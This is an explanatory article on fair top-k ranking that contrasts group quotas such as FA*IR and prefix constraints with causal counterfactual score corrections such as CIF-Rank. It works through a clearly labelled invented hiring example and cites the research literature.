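# Group quotas and causal score corrections in ranking: what each costs at the top k

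## What do a quota and a causal correction each change in a ranking?

Fair ranking is an area of computer science that studies how to order people for a limited number of jobs, university places or benefits without disadvantaging anyone for their race, gender or a similar trait. It grew out of research on classification, where a program makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each person. In a ranking, one candidate can move up only if another moves down. Two proposed remedies are the group quota, which reserves places for groups, and the causal correction, which re-estimates every candidate's score as if all of them had belonged to the same group. On the same list, the two can select different people and leave the selector worse off by different amounts.

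### The moving company

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, compare a quota with a causal correction using the example of an imaginary moving company that is hiring. The company records each applicant's gender, race and weight-lifting score, X, and assigns an overall qualification score, Y. It ranks the applicants by Y and hires from the top. Lifting counts heavily towards Y, and men in this example lift more on average than women, so part of the gender gap in Y is related to the work. Women and Black applicants also lose points for reasons unrelated to the work, so a Black woman who lifts as much as a White man will typically get a lower Y.

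The setting comes from Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a paper on measuring which inputs drive a program's decisions. In their version, an analyst finds that a hiring program approves 20% of women. The analyst replaces every woman's entry for gender with a random value, and the number of approvals does not change. Randomizing their entries for lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. So lifting ability drives this program's decisions, and gender only looks influential because it is correlated with lifting ability. The difference matters to the company because an employer can sometimes defend a lifting test as necessary to the business, but can't defend marking women down for being women.

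Yang and colleagues made the case harder by also letting gender and race affect the score directly. They simulated 2,000 applicants, 37% of them women and 37% Black, with gender and race independent. They ranked everyone by Y and looked at the top 50, 100 and 200. White men were about 40% of the applicants and took 62 to 64% of the places, while white women were 23% and took 6%.

### Measuring who gets in

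Score-based ranking sorts candidates by a score that each of them already has. In the main alternative, learning to rank, a program first has to predict the scores from past examples. The top k are the k highest-placed candidates, who receive the benefit, and k is the cutoff. A company with four vacancies, for example, has k = 4. Order within the top k doesn't matter if all k get the same job, but it does if they form a shortlist that a recruiter reads from the top down. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on the software that sorts job applications, takes up an earlier argument that candidates near the top get a disproportionate share of recruiters' attention, whether or not they get hired.

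A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or gender, for which legal or ethical norms require a fair ranking. The simplest fairness check uses a group's representation ratio, which is its share of the top k divided by its share of the pool (Yang and colleagues call it the selection rate). The simulated White women have 6% of the places and make up 23% of the applicants, so their ratio is about 0.26. The White men's ratio is about 1.6. Demographic parity holds when every group has a ratio of 1.

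Parity depends on which groups one counts. Suppose that White men, Black men, White women and Black women each make up a quarter of a pool, and that a company hires two White women and two Black men. Half of the hires are women and half are Black, so parity holds for both gender and race, but the company has hired no Black women. Black women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more protected attributes together. Yang and colleagues credit the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw with the observation that a process can look fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair to such a group. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) cites case studies in which the disadvantage of belonging to two disadvantaged groups was more than the sum of the separate disadvantages. One technical solution is to count the combination as a separate group with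 its own target. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) does this by adding the label "Black Female" to those candidates' records.

### What a quota changes

A group quota changes how places are allocated without changing anyone's score. The selector decides in advance how many of the top k places each group gets, here in proportion to its share of the pool, and fills them with the group's highest scorers. The order within each group therefore stays the same, and the selector doesn't need a theory of why one group scores lower than another.

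In Cai's college admissions example, an officer gives school grades and SAT scores equal weight and admits the top 500 applicants. This group includes 150 women and 30 Black students, but the college wants at least 200 women (40%) and 50 Black students (10%). A quota is attractive here because it guarantees those minimums, whatever caused the shortfall.

Ignoring causes is also a quota's weakness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), describes two ways group shares can mislead. A ranking may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. A parity test will still flag the ranking, and correcting it may reduce utility. The shares may also look fine even though the ranking consistently places people from the protected group below others with identical qualifications.

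The second possibility can arise in an ordinary setting. In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, the first version of their paper, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) also simulated a moving company where Black applicants lift more than White ones, perhaps because they have more experience of similar jobs. They stress that this is hypothetical. The direct penalty for race is the same as before, but the extra lifting offsets part of it, so an outsider would see a smaller gap in Y. Anyone who looked only at shares would conclude that this company discriminates less.

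### What a causal correction changes

A causal correction changes the scores but not the selection rule, so the selector still takes the k highest scores after correction. To correct the scores, the selector needs a causal account of how the original ones arose.

Such an account usually takes the form of a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the moving company example, arrows run from gender to lifting, and from lifting, gender and race to the qualification score. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that has a cause in the graph, with an error term for whatever the graph leaves out about the individual. Lifting is a mediator here, a variable through which a protected attribute affects the score. Gender therefore affects the score both directly and through lifting, while race, in the main version of the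 example, affects it only directly.

The selector can use the model to calculate a counterfactual score, which is the score a particular applicant would have had if she had been a White man, for example, or if he had been a Black woman. The calculation keeps whatever is individual about the applicant, so the result is not simply the other group's average score. Someone who lifts far more than is typical for her group keeps that surplus. Changing the entry on the form, as Datta and colleagues' analyst did, is not always enough. If gender affects lifting, then changing gender also changes the lifting score, which in turn changes Y.

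The company has to decide, and defend, whether gender may still affect the ranking through lifting scores. It may regard lifting as a legitimate basis for hiring movers even though women lift less on average. Lifting is then a resolving mediator, and the correction keeps each applicant's observed lifting score and removes only the direct effects of gender and race. Yang and colleagues treat lifting this way in their main comparison. If the company does not accept lifting as a legitimate basis, the correction also credits each woman with what she would have lifted as a man, according to the model. Yang and colleagues liken the effect to affirmative action. They score everyone as a member of one baseline group, Black women, and call the choice of baseline "essentially arbitrary".

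A causal correction doesn't guarantee any group a particular share of the top k. A group can end up above or below its share of the pool, depending on the model and on who applied. The correction does provide a reason for each change in a score, but that reason is only as good as the causal graph. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and in general untestable. They also acknowledge an older objection, that race and gender are fixed traits that define a person and so are not causes. They reply that the model is a simplification, useful for reaching agreement within an inclusive vetting process but not for rubber-stamping a decision. This defence is modest, and it depends mostly on how well the vetting is done.

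The two methods reflect different ideas of equal opportunity. Zehlike and colleagues classify most of the quota-like methods they survey under luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not lose out through circumstances they didn't choose. Ranking each group separately is one way to act on that view. They classify the causal method under John Rawls's idea of fair equality of opportunity, since it is meant to reconstruct the qualifications people would have had if equally talented people had had equal prospects. In their scheme, both approaches assume that group differences in scores come from biased measurement. The moving company fits that assumption only partly, because once it accepts lifting as a resolving variable, it accepts one group difference as real and disputes the others.

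The survey also describes a remedy that changes the scoring formula for everybody. Cai prefers this remedy, in which the admissions officer shifts the weights from 50–50 to, say, 60–40 in favour of grades, until the top 500 include enough women and enough Black students. Every applicant then faces the same formula, which may be legally safer, but there may be no acceptable set of weights that meets both targets.

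### Sixteen applicants

A small pool makes the difference between a quota and a correction easier to follow. The one below is invented, and its numbers describe no real group of people. Sixteen people apply to the moving company, four from each of the four groups. A man's lifting score X is 60 plus an individual residual, and a woman's is 50 plus an individual residual; the residual is negative for someone who lifts less than that starting figure. The qualification score then follows a fixed rule:

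Y = X − 6 (if the applicant is Black) − 2 (if the applicant is a woman)

A Black woman loses both amounts, 8 points in all. The company in this example knows these coefficients exactly, but a real company would have to estimate them. The example is also simpler than Yang and colleagues' model, which allows an extra penalty for the combination of race and gender. Its direct penalty is larger for race than for gender, the reverse of their simulation.

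In the table, WM stands for White man, BM for Black man, WW for White woman and BW for Black woman. Within each group, lifters are numbered from strongest to weakest.

| Place by Y | Applicant | Residual | Lifting score X | Points deducted | Qualification score Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WM1 | +9 | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| 2 | WM2 | +5 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 3 | BM1 | +10 | 70 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | WM3 | +3 | 63 | 0 | 63 |
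| 5 | BM2 | +8 | 68 | 6 | 62 |
| 6 | WW1 | +11 | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| 7 | BW1 | +16 | 66 | 8 | 58 |
| 8 | BM3 | 0 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| 9 | WM4 | −7 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 10 | WW2 | +3 | 53 | 2 | 51 |
| 11 | BM4 | −6 | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| 12 | WW3 | −1 | 49 | 2 | 47 |
| 13 | BW2 | +2 | 52 | 8 | 44 |
| 14 | WW4 | −5 | 45 | 2 | 43 |
| 15 | BW3 | −2 | 48 | 8 | 40 |
| 16 | BW4 | −4 | 46 | 8 | 38 |

With four vacancies and no correction, the company hires three White men and one Black man. The four hires' Y scores total 261. White men have a representation ratio of 3, Black men 1, and women of either race 0. The company rejects BM2 and BW1, although both lift more than WM2 and WM3, whom it hires.

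With eight vacancies, the company hires three White men, three Black men, one White woman and one Black woman, for a total of 494. Men of both races have a ratio of 1.5 and women of both races 0.5. The hires are exactly proportional by race, with four White and four Black, so a company that checked only race would find nothing to fix. Yet every Black applicant still has a six-point deficit. BM4, for example, lifts more than WM4 but ranks two places below him.

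The company has to choose between reserving places by race, by gender or by both, and leaving the places open but re-estimating the scores. The uncorrected ranking has the highest possible total of Y at each cutoff, 261 points for the top four and 494 for the top eight. Any other selection loses some of those points, and the fraction lost is the utility loss at k. But the points may not all be worth keeping, because up to eight per applicant have nothing to do with lifting.

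## How does a quota fill the top k?

Filling a proportional quota takes only sorting and counting. The selector follows four steps:

1. Split the candidates by group and sort each group by observed score, Y.
2. Multiply k by each group's share of the pool to get its number of places, and round any fractions.
3. Take that many candidates from the top of each group's list.
4. Merge the chosen candidates into one list, again in order of Y.

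Suppose the moving company sets a quota by race, one of the attributes it could choose. Eight of its 16 applicants are White and eight are Black, so each group gets 4 × 8/16 = 2 of the four vacancies. The company selects the two highest White scorers, WM1 (69 points) and WM2 (65), and the two highest Black scorers, BM1 (64) and BM2 (62). Compared with the uncorrected ranking, BM2 replaces WM3, who scored 63, and the total score drops from 261 to 260.

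With eight vacancies, each group gets four places. The White places go to WM1, WM2, WM3 and WW1, and the Black places to BM1, BM2, BW1 and BM3. The company would have hired the same eight people without a quota, because its uncorrected top eight included four from each group.

No other selection with the same number of people from each group has a higher total Y. To choose different people while keeping those numbers, the company would have to replace someone with a lower scorer from the same group.

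### Rounding, minimums and maximums

A group's share of the places is often not a whole number. With five vacancies, each race's share is 2.5 places. Rounding both shares up would take six places, so the company might round both down and give the leftover place to the best remaining candidate. That candidate is WM3, who has 63 points to BM3's 54, so the company would hire three White men and two Black men.

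Rounding down hurts small groups most. A group that makes up 10% of the pool has no guaranteed place until k reaches 10. Dividing the pool into more groups makes this worse because each group's share gets smaller.

A selector can also set a range instead of a single number. *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives every group a minimum, rounded down, and a maximum, rounded up. Suppose the company has six vacancies and sets the minimum and maximum shares at a quarter for each of the four race-and-gender groups. A quarter of six is 1.5, so each group must get one or two places. WM1, BM1, WW1 and BW1 fill the guaranteed places. On scores alone, the other two would go to WM2 and WM3, but WM3 would be the third White man, one over the maximum, so BM2 gets the job with 62 points to WM3's 63.

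An exact quota sets the minimum and maximum to the same number, so it can take places away from people it was meant to help. The uncorrected top eight has three Black men. An exact quota for the four groups would allow only two, so BM3 would lose his place even though the company's scoring already takes six points off his score. A minimum for Black applicants, with no maximum, would let him keep his place.

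### Who comes first on the list

A quota on the whole top k determines who is selected, but the scores still determine their order. In the four-vacancy example, the merged list is WM1, WM2, BM1, BM2, with both Black applicants at the bottom. If this is a shortlist and the manager stops after two interviews, neither Black applicant is interviewed.

The survey by Zehlike and colleagues illustrates the problem with eight college applicants, four men and four women. The top four by score are three men and one woman. A quota on the top four replaces the lowest-scoring man with the next-best woman, but both women still rank below both men. The remedy is to apply the quota to every prefix, meaning the first place, the first two places and so on up to the first k. The college then also has to swap the second and third candidates, so that men and women alternate.

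The moving company could require that at least half the places in every prefix, rounded down, go to Black applicants. Its list would then be WM1, BM1, WM2, BM2. These are the same four people, but a manager who stops after two interviews has now met one from each group. The disadvantage falls on WM2, who now ranks below BM1 despite having a higher score. A prefix quota also suits a company that doesn't yet know how many vacancies it will have, because the list is close to proportional wherever the company cuts it.

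### FA\*IR

A strict prefix quota reacts to differences that chance could easily produce. If a coin toss decided the race of each candidate on the list, the first two would both be White a quarter of the time. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by intervening only when chance would rarely produce so few protected candidates in a prefix.

The selector chooses a target share, p, and a significance level, α. For the first i places, F(x; i, p) is the binomial probability of getting x or fewer heads in i tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A prefix with x protected candidates passes if F(x; i, p) is greater than α. Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The chance of no heads in three tosses is 0.125, so a list can go three places without a protected candidate. The chance of none in four is 0.0625, which is below 0.1, so at least one of the first four has to come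 from the protected group. Repeating the calculation gives a minimum for every prefix:

| First i places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum under the binomial test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Half the places, rounded down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

FA\*IR sorts the protected candidates into one queue and everyone else into another. At each place in the ranking, if the list would fall short of the minimum without another protected candidate, it takes the first person in the protected queue. Otherwise it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues. Zehlike and colleagues proved that the resulting ranking keeps the score order within each group and departs from it between groups only as far as the minimums require.

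The test is lenient. In the moving company's uncorrected ranking, Black applicants are in third, fifth, seventh and eighth place, which satisfies every minimum in the table up to eight. FA\*IR would therefore change nothing, whereas the proportional quota gave WM3's job to BM2. If the company protected women instead, FA\*IR would move WW1 up from sixth to fourth, because there are no women in the first four places. She would get the last of four jobs, but under a proportional quota the company would have hired two women. Even at 12 places, a target of one half guarantees the protected group only a third of the list.

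Zehlike and colleagues tried the test on search results from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. Searches for economists and for copywriters each returned one woman in the top 10, in first place for economists and seventh for copywriters, while women made up 27% of the top 40. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the test requires at least one woman in the first five places and at least two in the first nine. The copywriter list therefore fails at the fifth place and the economist list at the ninth.

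A ranking has to pass a test at every place, and each test can wrongly reject a fair ranking. For example, a ranking is fair by construction if a coin toss at each place decides whether the next candidate comes from the protected group. With the minimums in the table, a new failure can occur only where the minimum rises, at the 4th, 7th, 9th and 12th places. The chance that this ranking has failed by each of those places is 6%, 9%, 13% and 15% respectively, so the overall error rate passes the intended 10% by the ninth place.

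FA\*IR lowers the threshold for the individual tests until the overall chance of rejecting a fair ranking is 10%. It calculates that chance by working from one rise in the minimum to the next, because the standard correction for repeated tests assumes that they are independent. These tests overlap, since a list that is short of protected candidates at one position is likely to be short at the next. For a target of one half, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.0207 in a list of 100 and to 0.0096 in a list of 1,000. For some short lists with low targets, no threshold gives exactly 10%.

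This correction weakens the guarantee at the top of long lists. It moves the latest allowed position for the first protected candidate from fourth place to sixth in a list of 100 and seventh in a list of 1,000, so a recruiter who reads only the first five names of either list may see no protected candidates.

### Several groups at once

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, extend quotas from the single protected group in FA\*IR to any number of groups. Their method assigns a value to placing each candidate at each position. The user sets lower and upper limits on the number of candidates from each group in every prefix, and the task is to find the most valuable ranking within those limits. FA\*IR's table of minimums can supply the lower limits.

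If each candidate belongs to at most one group and there are only upper limits, it is optimal to go down the list and give each place to the most valuable remaining candidate who doesn't break a limit. Adding lower limits requires a slower method, but it still runs in polynomial time.

Overlapping groups are harder, because each candidate then counts towards several limits. Suppose the moving company has four vacancies and wants exactly two women and exactly two Black employees. It could hire two Black women and two White men, or two Black men and two White women, or one person from each of the four groups. The best teams of these three kinds total 236, 236 and 250 points respectively, so the company should hire one person from each group. It can't find this team by filling the race quota first and the gender quota afterwards, because filling the race quota alone would select four men.

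Two attributes leave few combinations to compare, but the number grows quickly as the selector adds more. Celis and colleagues proved that once candidates can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any ranking satisfies all the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A Black woman with a disability, for example, belongs to three groups that a selector might want to protect. The proof treats selection as a packing problem in which each candidate takes up a slot in every group he or she belongs to, each group has few slots, and the question is whether enough candidates fit.

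The result describes the worst case, which most selectors will not meet. Celis and colleagues also give an exact method that works well when there are few distinct combinations of labels, and the moving company has four. For larger problems with upper limits, they offer a fast approximation, but it can let a group take up to twice its limit, which is a large violation for a quota. They mainly had images and web pages in mind, and they note that ranking people may need more thought because group membership would then affect a person's chance of getting near the top.

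More recent work extends these limits to rankings that combine several opinions. Suppose five interviewers each rank the applicants and the company wants one fair shortlist. Chakraborty and colleagues look for the shortlist that moves candidates the least in total from the places the interviewers gave them. A common approach to such problems assigns fractions of a place and then rounds them, which often breaks the fairness limits. For groups that don't overlap, they proved that an optimal shortlist without fractions always exists and that a program can find it in polynomial time. Theirs is the first optimal method for this problem. For a ranking of all the applicants, they guarantee at most twice the smallest possible movement, down from three times.

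The interviewers may also consider some candidates equally good. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs*, allow ties in the final list, so the selector doesn't have to invent an order within a tier of tied candidates. They use a prefix quota, applying the group limits to the first tier, then to the first two tiers together, and so on.

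### Adjusting the weights instead

All of these methods reserve places in some form. Cai's alternative adjusts the weights in the scoring formula instead. The selector sets a range of acceptable weights, such as 45 to 55% for school grades, and a program searches that range for the fair formula closest to the original. If there is none, the selector has to widen the range or give up a target. The method needs at least two scoring attributes, so it would not help a company that measures only lifting.

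*Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, deals with a single protected group, using one algorithm for small k and another, based on integer programming, for large k. Cai extends the approach to several groups and finds that ties then become a serious difficulty. In one example, five candidates compete for two places and are scored on two equally weighted attributes. One scores 0.9 on both and is clearly first. Two others tie for second place, one with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 and the other with 0.5 and 0.6. If they belong to different groups, whether the formula is fair may depend on who wins the tie.

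Checking a single formula can take a long time when there are many tied candidates and many groups. Cai proved that the check is NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited. In the proof, everyone has the same score, and the problem is to decide whether some k candidates include at least one member of every group. This is Set Cover, a known hard problem.

A program can try every combination of k candidates, which takes about n^k steps for n candidates. Cai showed that for small k, no algorithm does much better, even with a moderate number of groups, if the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis is true. For k = 2, the hypothesis is that no algorithm can find two candidates with no group in common, one from each of two lists, much faster than by comparing every pair.

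This second result has lost its main support. The Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis was credible largely because it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both the strong version and the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis is still open, and the new algorithms are not known to break it. As Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the implications of a failed hypothesis can still be true. There may be a much faster way to check a formula, but nobody has found one.

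An older bound, for one protected group and at least three scoring attributes, relied on the conjecture that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes roughly n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted that conjecture too, as Fischer (2026) recounts in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, so this bound has also lost its support. The NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on any of these conjectures.

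This is not a problem when there are few groups and k is small. Candidates with the same combination of labels are interchangeable under a quota, so the program only has to decide how many to take from each combination. Two protected groups give four combinations, and five give 32. Cai uses this to check a formula in time proportional to the number of candidates.

### What the selector has to know

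A quota requires a group label for every candidate and a target share for every group it covers. The target here is the group's share of the pool, but a selector can use a different one. Zehlike and colleagues mention a Spanish rule that at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts must be women, and a US goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in federal agencies. They point out that such rules don't generally demand full parity, since qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons.

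Labels are a problem for traits that vary by degree, such as age. An age quota needs a cutoff, such as 40, which means treating a 41-year-old like a 64-year-old and unlike a 39-year-old. In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) avoid a cutoff by measuring how strongly age correlates with position in the ranking and swapping neighbouring candidates until the correlation is small enough. They proved that their method makes the fewest swaps possible. But the correlation covers the whole ranking, so the method doesn't guarantee older applicants any particular number of the top k places.

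The labels and targets don't show why one group scores lower. Users of FA\*IR have to judge that themselves, and they must already know that the ranking is unfair and how much to correct it.

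## How does a causal correction recompute the scores?

To recompute the scores, the selector writes the causal model as equations and fits them to the applicants' records. Yang and colleagues released software for this, called CIF-Rank.

### The equations

The moving company needs one equation for the lifting score X and another for the qualification score Y. Let G be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let R be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White applicants. Then:

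X = f(G, R) + u

Y = h(X, G, R) + v

The function f gives the typical lifting score for someone of that gender and race, and h gives the typical qualification score for someone of that gender and race who lifts that much. The errors u and v account for other influences on each score, such as years of training in u and a good interview in v.

Yang and colleagues build h from separate effects plus a term for the combination of race and gender:

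h(X, G, R) = a + bX + cG + dR + mGR

The product GR is 1 only for Black women, so m is what they gain or lose beyond the separate effects of race and gender. In the invented pool of 16 applicants, f is 60 − 10G, b is 1, c is −2 and d is −6, while a, m and every applicant's v are zero.

Leaving out m can do harm. Suppose the company took 3 further points from Black women. An equation without m, fitted to four groups of equal size, would split those points between the effects of race and gender. After the correction, a Black woman would still be 1.5 points behind a Black man or a White woman who lifts just as much.

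### Recomputing a score

The company then takes four steps:

1. Fit both equations to the pool.
2. Subtract each applicant's predicted X and Y from the observed values. The residuals are estimates of u and v.
3. Replace everyone's gender and race with those of the baseline group, here Black women.
4. Recompute the scores with the residuals unchanged, and sort.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies this standard method for computing counterfactuals to law students' first-year grades. The paper describes three levels of assumptions, and adding an error to each equation falls under the strongest. The weakest level uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. That would be safer, but the moving company has no such variables, since gender affects both lifting and the qualification score.

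WM2, the White man in second place, lifts 65. The equation predicts 60 for a man, so his residual is +5. If the company accepts lifting as a legitimate basis for hiring, it keeps the 65 and subtracts the 8 points that a Black woman would lose, which leaves him with 57. If it doesn't, it first calculates what he would have lifted as a Black woman, 50 + 5 = 55, and then subtracts the 8 points, which leaves 47. BW1 already belongs to the baseline group, so she keeps her score of 58 in both cases and now ranks above him.

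### Which differences to keep

The term "resolving" comes from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), which looks for any influence of a protected attribute that no resolving variable accounts for. A selector can treat a mediator as resolving for one attribute but not for another. For example, the company might accept that men lift more than women but reject a racial gap in lifting that came from unequal access to earlier jobs.

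In the formulas below, x, g and r are the applicant's lifting score, gender and race, and g′ and r′ are the baseline group's gender and race. The last column applies each formula to a White man who lifts 64, using a variant of the example in which Black applicants lift 4 points less than White applicants of the same gender.

| Lifting is | Corrected score | Lifting score the company uses |
|---|---|---|
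| Resolving | h(x, g′, r′) + v | 64 |
| Non-resolving | h(f(g′, r′) + u, g′, r′) + v | 50 |
| Resolving for race only | h(f(g′, r) + u, g′, r′) + v | 54 |
| Resolving for gender only | h(f(g, r′) + u, g′, r′) + v | 60 |

In the original pool, race has no effect on lifting, so the company only has to decide about gender. The two possible decisions give these rankings, with corrected scores in brackets:

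| Place | Lifting resolving | Lifting non-resolving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BM1 (62) | BW1 (58) |
| 2 | WM1 (61) | WW1 (53) |
| 3 | BM2 (60) | BM1 (52) |
| 4 | BW1 (58) | WM1 (51) |
| 5 | WM2 (57) | BM2 (50) |
| 6 | WM3 (55) | WM2 (47) |
| 7 | WW1 (53) | WM3 or WW2 (45) |
| 8 | BM3 (52) | WM3 or WW2 (45) |

If lifting is treated as a resolving mediator, everyone loses the same 8 points, so the company ranks applicants by lifting score. Two Black men, one White man and one Black woman get the four jobs, with BM2 and BW1 replacing WM2 and WM3. With eight vacancies, the company hires the same eight people as it would without any correction.

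If lifting is a non-resolving mediator, candidates are ranked by residual, and the top four include one person from each group. BM1, WM1 and BW1 get jobs whichever way the company treats lifting. The fourth job goes to BM2 if lifting is resolving and to WW1 if it isn't. The top eight include three White men, two Black men, two White women and one Black woman, which is not proportional.

No data can settle whether a mediator is legitimate. Yang and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to correct less, for example by treating a mediator as resolving. A moving company can probably meet that burden for lifting ability. The burden is harder to meet for prior arrests, because they partly reflect where the police patrol and whom they stop. Yang and colleagues use prior arrests as a mediator when they rank defendants by COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending.

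### When the ranking counts as fair

Yang and colleagues call a ranking counterfactually fair if each applicant would have had the same chance of every place as a member of any other group. Formally, let A be race and gender together. For every place j, every lifting score x and every pair of groups a and a′:

P(place j as a member of a | X = x, A = a) = P(place j as a member of a′ | X = x, A = a)

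Both sides describe the same applicant, who really belongs to group a. The value of a resolving mediator stays fixed on both sides. The definition adapts the one Kusner and colleagues gave for predictions.

CIF-Rank meets this definition if the causal model is correct and identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine its equations. A corrected score depends only on the baseline group, the residuals and the observed value of any resolving mediator. None of these changes when we imagine the applicant in a different group, so the applicant's place in the ranking doesn't change either. The guarantee is only approximate when the equations are estimated.

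A small estimation error can decide who gets a job. WM3 and WW2 tie for seventh place in the non-resolving ranking because both have a residual of +3. If the company estimated the gender gap in lifting from these 16 applicants, it would get 10.25 points instead of the true 10. WW2 would then move ahead and, with seven vacancies, get the last job. If the two tie, the definition requires a random choice between them. Breaking the tie by original score would favour WM3, partly because of the penalty the company was trying to remove.

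Changing the baseline group doesn't change the ranking if lifting is fully resolving or fully non-resolving. In Yang and colleagues' equation for Y, a point of lifting changes Y by the same amount for everyone, so a new baseline adds the same constant to every corrected score. It is therefore fair to call the choice of baseline "essentially arbitrary" in these cases.

The choice of reference group can change the ranking if lifting counts for more in one group than in another. Suppose a point of lifting adds one point to a man's qualification score and half a point to a woman's. One applicant lifts 70 with a v of zero, and another lifts 60 with a v of +7. Leaving constants aside, the stronger lifter wins 70 to 67 if everyone is scored as a man, but loses 37 to 35 if everyone is scored as a woman. Yang and colleagues suggest other choices, including the most advantaged group or an average over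 all groups, but leave comparing them to future work.

A baseline can also be a number, such as an age, so the selector can correct for age without choosing a cutoff. Yang and colleagues simulated applicants whose lifting ability declines slightly from age 45 and more steeply from 55. A race quota left older applicants as far behind as before, but the correction nearly eliminated the effect of age on selection.

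### Ranking new applicants

For learning to rank, Yang and colleagues correct the records of past applicants before training the program on them. The company can then correct new applicants' records with the same causal model or rank them uncorrected. It may have to rank them uncorrected if, for example, it doesn't ask new applicants for their race.

The fairness guarantee applies only if the company corrects the new records too. Suppose lifting is non-resolving, so the program was trained on records in which everyone lifts as a Black woman would. A new applicant like WW1 lifts 61, 11 points above what the equation predicts for a woman. A man like WM2 lifts 65, 5 points above the prediction for a man. The program will rank him first if it is given the raw scores, but correction lowers his score to 55 and leaves hers at 61. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, average precision, which measures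 how well a program recovers the right top k, was 91% with corrected new records and 27% with uncorrected ones. The mismatch between training and new records is smaller for a resolving mediator, because the correction does not change its values.

### Starting from a finished ranking

CIF-Rank needs observed scores and a causal graph chosen in advance. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) describes an earlier method that needs neither and starts from a finished ranking and the candidates' profiles.

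The correction first turns places into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the gap between two candidates' scores to set the probability that one ranks above the other. Equal scores give each candidate a 50% chance of ranking higher, and a one-point lead gives a 73% chance. A single ranking shows the order of the scores but not their spacing. Stretching all the gaps always makes the observed order more likely, so the fitted gaps depend partly on when the fitting procedure stops.

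Next, they learn the graph with the PC algorithm, which tests whether variables are independent when others are held fixed. They assume that nothing in the data causes the protected attribute and that the score causes no other variable. They measure the protected attribute's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through what they call redlining attributes, such as a zip code. If either effect exceeds a threshold, here 5% of the favoured group's average score, they correct the ranking. Everyone in the same group with the same relevant attributes gets the same adjustment, and a program finds the smallest adjustments that bring both effects below the threshold.

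Wu and colleagues ask the selector to list the illegitimate mediators, and any mediator not on the list keeps its effect. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to correct for more mediators, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues recommend. The method also handles only one protected attribute at a time.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 German loan applicants, with age as the protected attribute and housing as the redlining attribute. When they built a ranking that used age directly, the method found a direct effect of 23%. When they left age out, the direct effect fell to 3%, below the threshold, while the indirect effect through housing was 6%. The method judged both rankings correctly. It found no discrimination in a third ranking, which ordered applicants by amount of credit, but that ranking failed the FA\*IR test at the 20th place. They see this as a sign that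 tests based on group shares can mislead, although nobody knew the right answer for that ranking.

### Hidden common causes

To separate the direct effect of gender from its effect through lifting, the company has to assume sequential ignorability. Roughly, this means that no hidden factor influences both the protected attributes and the later variables, or both lifting and the qualification score.

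Work experience could easily violate this assumption. Suppose experience accounts for a fifth of the variation in lifting among people of the same gender, and interviewers also reward it directly, with as many points as it adds to lifting. A company with no record of experience would find no penalty for women when it fits its equation for Y, even though each woman still loses 2 points. Because women average 10 points lower in lifting, a woman who lifts as much as a man has, on average, enough extra experience to add 2 points, and the direct reward for that experience offsets the penalty. If the company treats lifting as resolving, its correction will then do nothing for women.

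The non-resolving version avoids this error in a linear model because it removes the whole gender gap in Y. The company doesn't need to know how much of the gap comes from lifting and how much from the direct penalty. Other models are more prone to error. Each additional mediator may be affected by another hidden cause, and the assumption also fails if one mediator causes another.

A selector can't test for an unmeasured cause but can work out how strong it would have to be to matter. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They represent the hidden cause as a correlation between the errors of two equations, like u and v. For any maximum correlation, their program finds the worst unfairness that could result from assuming the errors were uncorrelated. Experts then judge whether a correlation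 strong enough to cause unacceptable unfairness is plausible. Even with strong hidden causes, predictions built on a causal model lost less of their fairness than ordinary predictions did, including those that left out the protected attribute.

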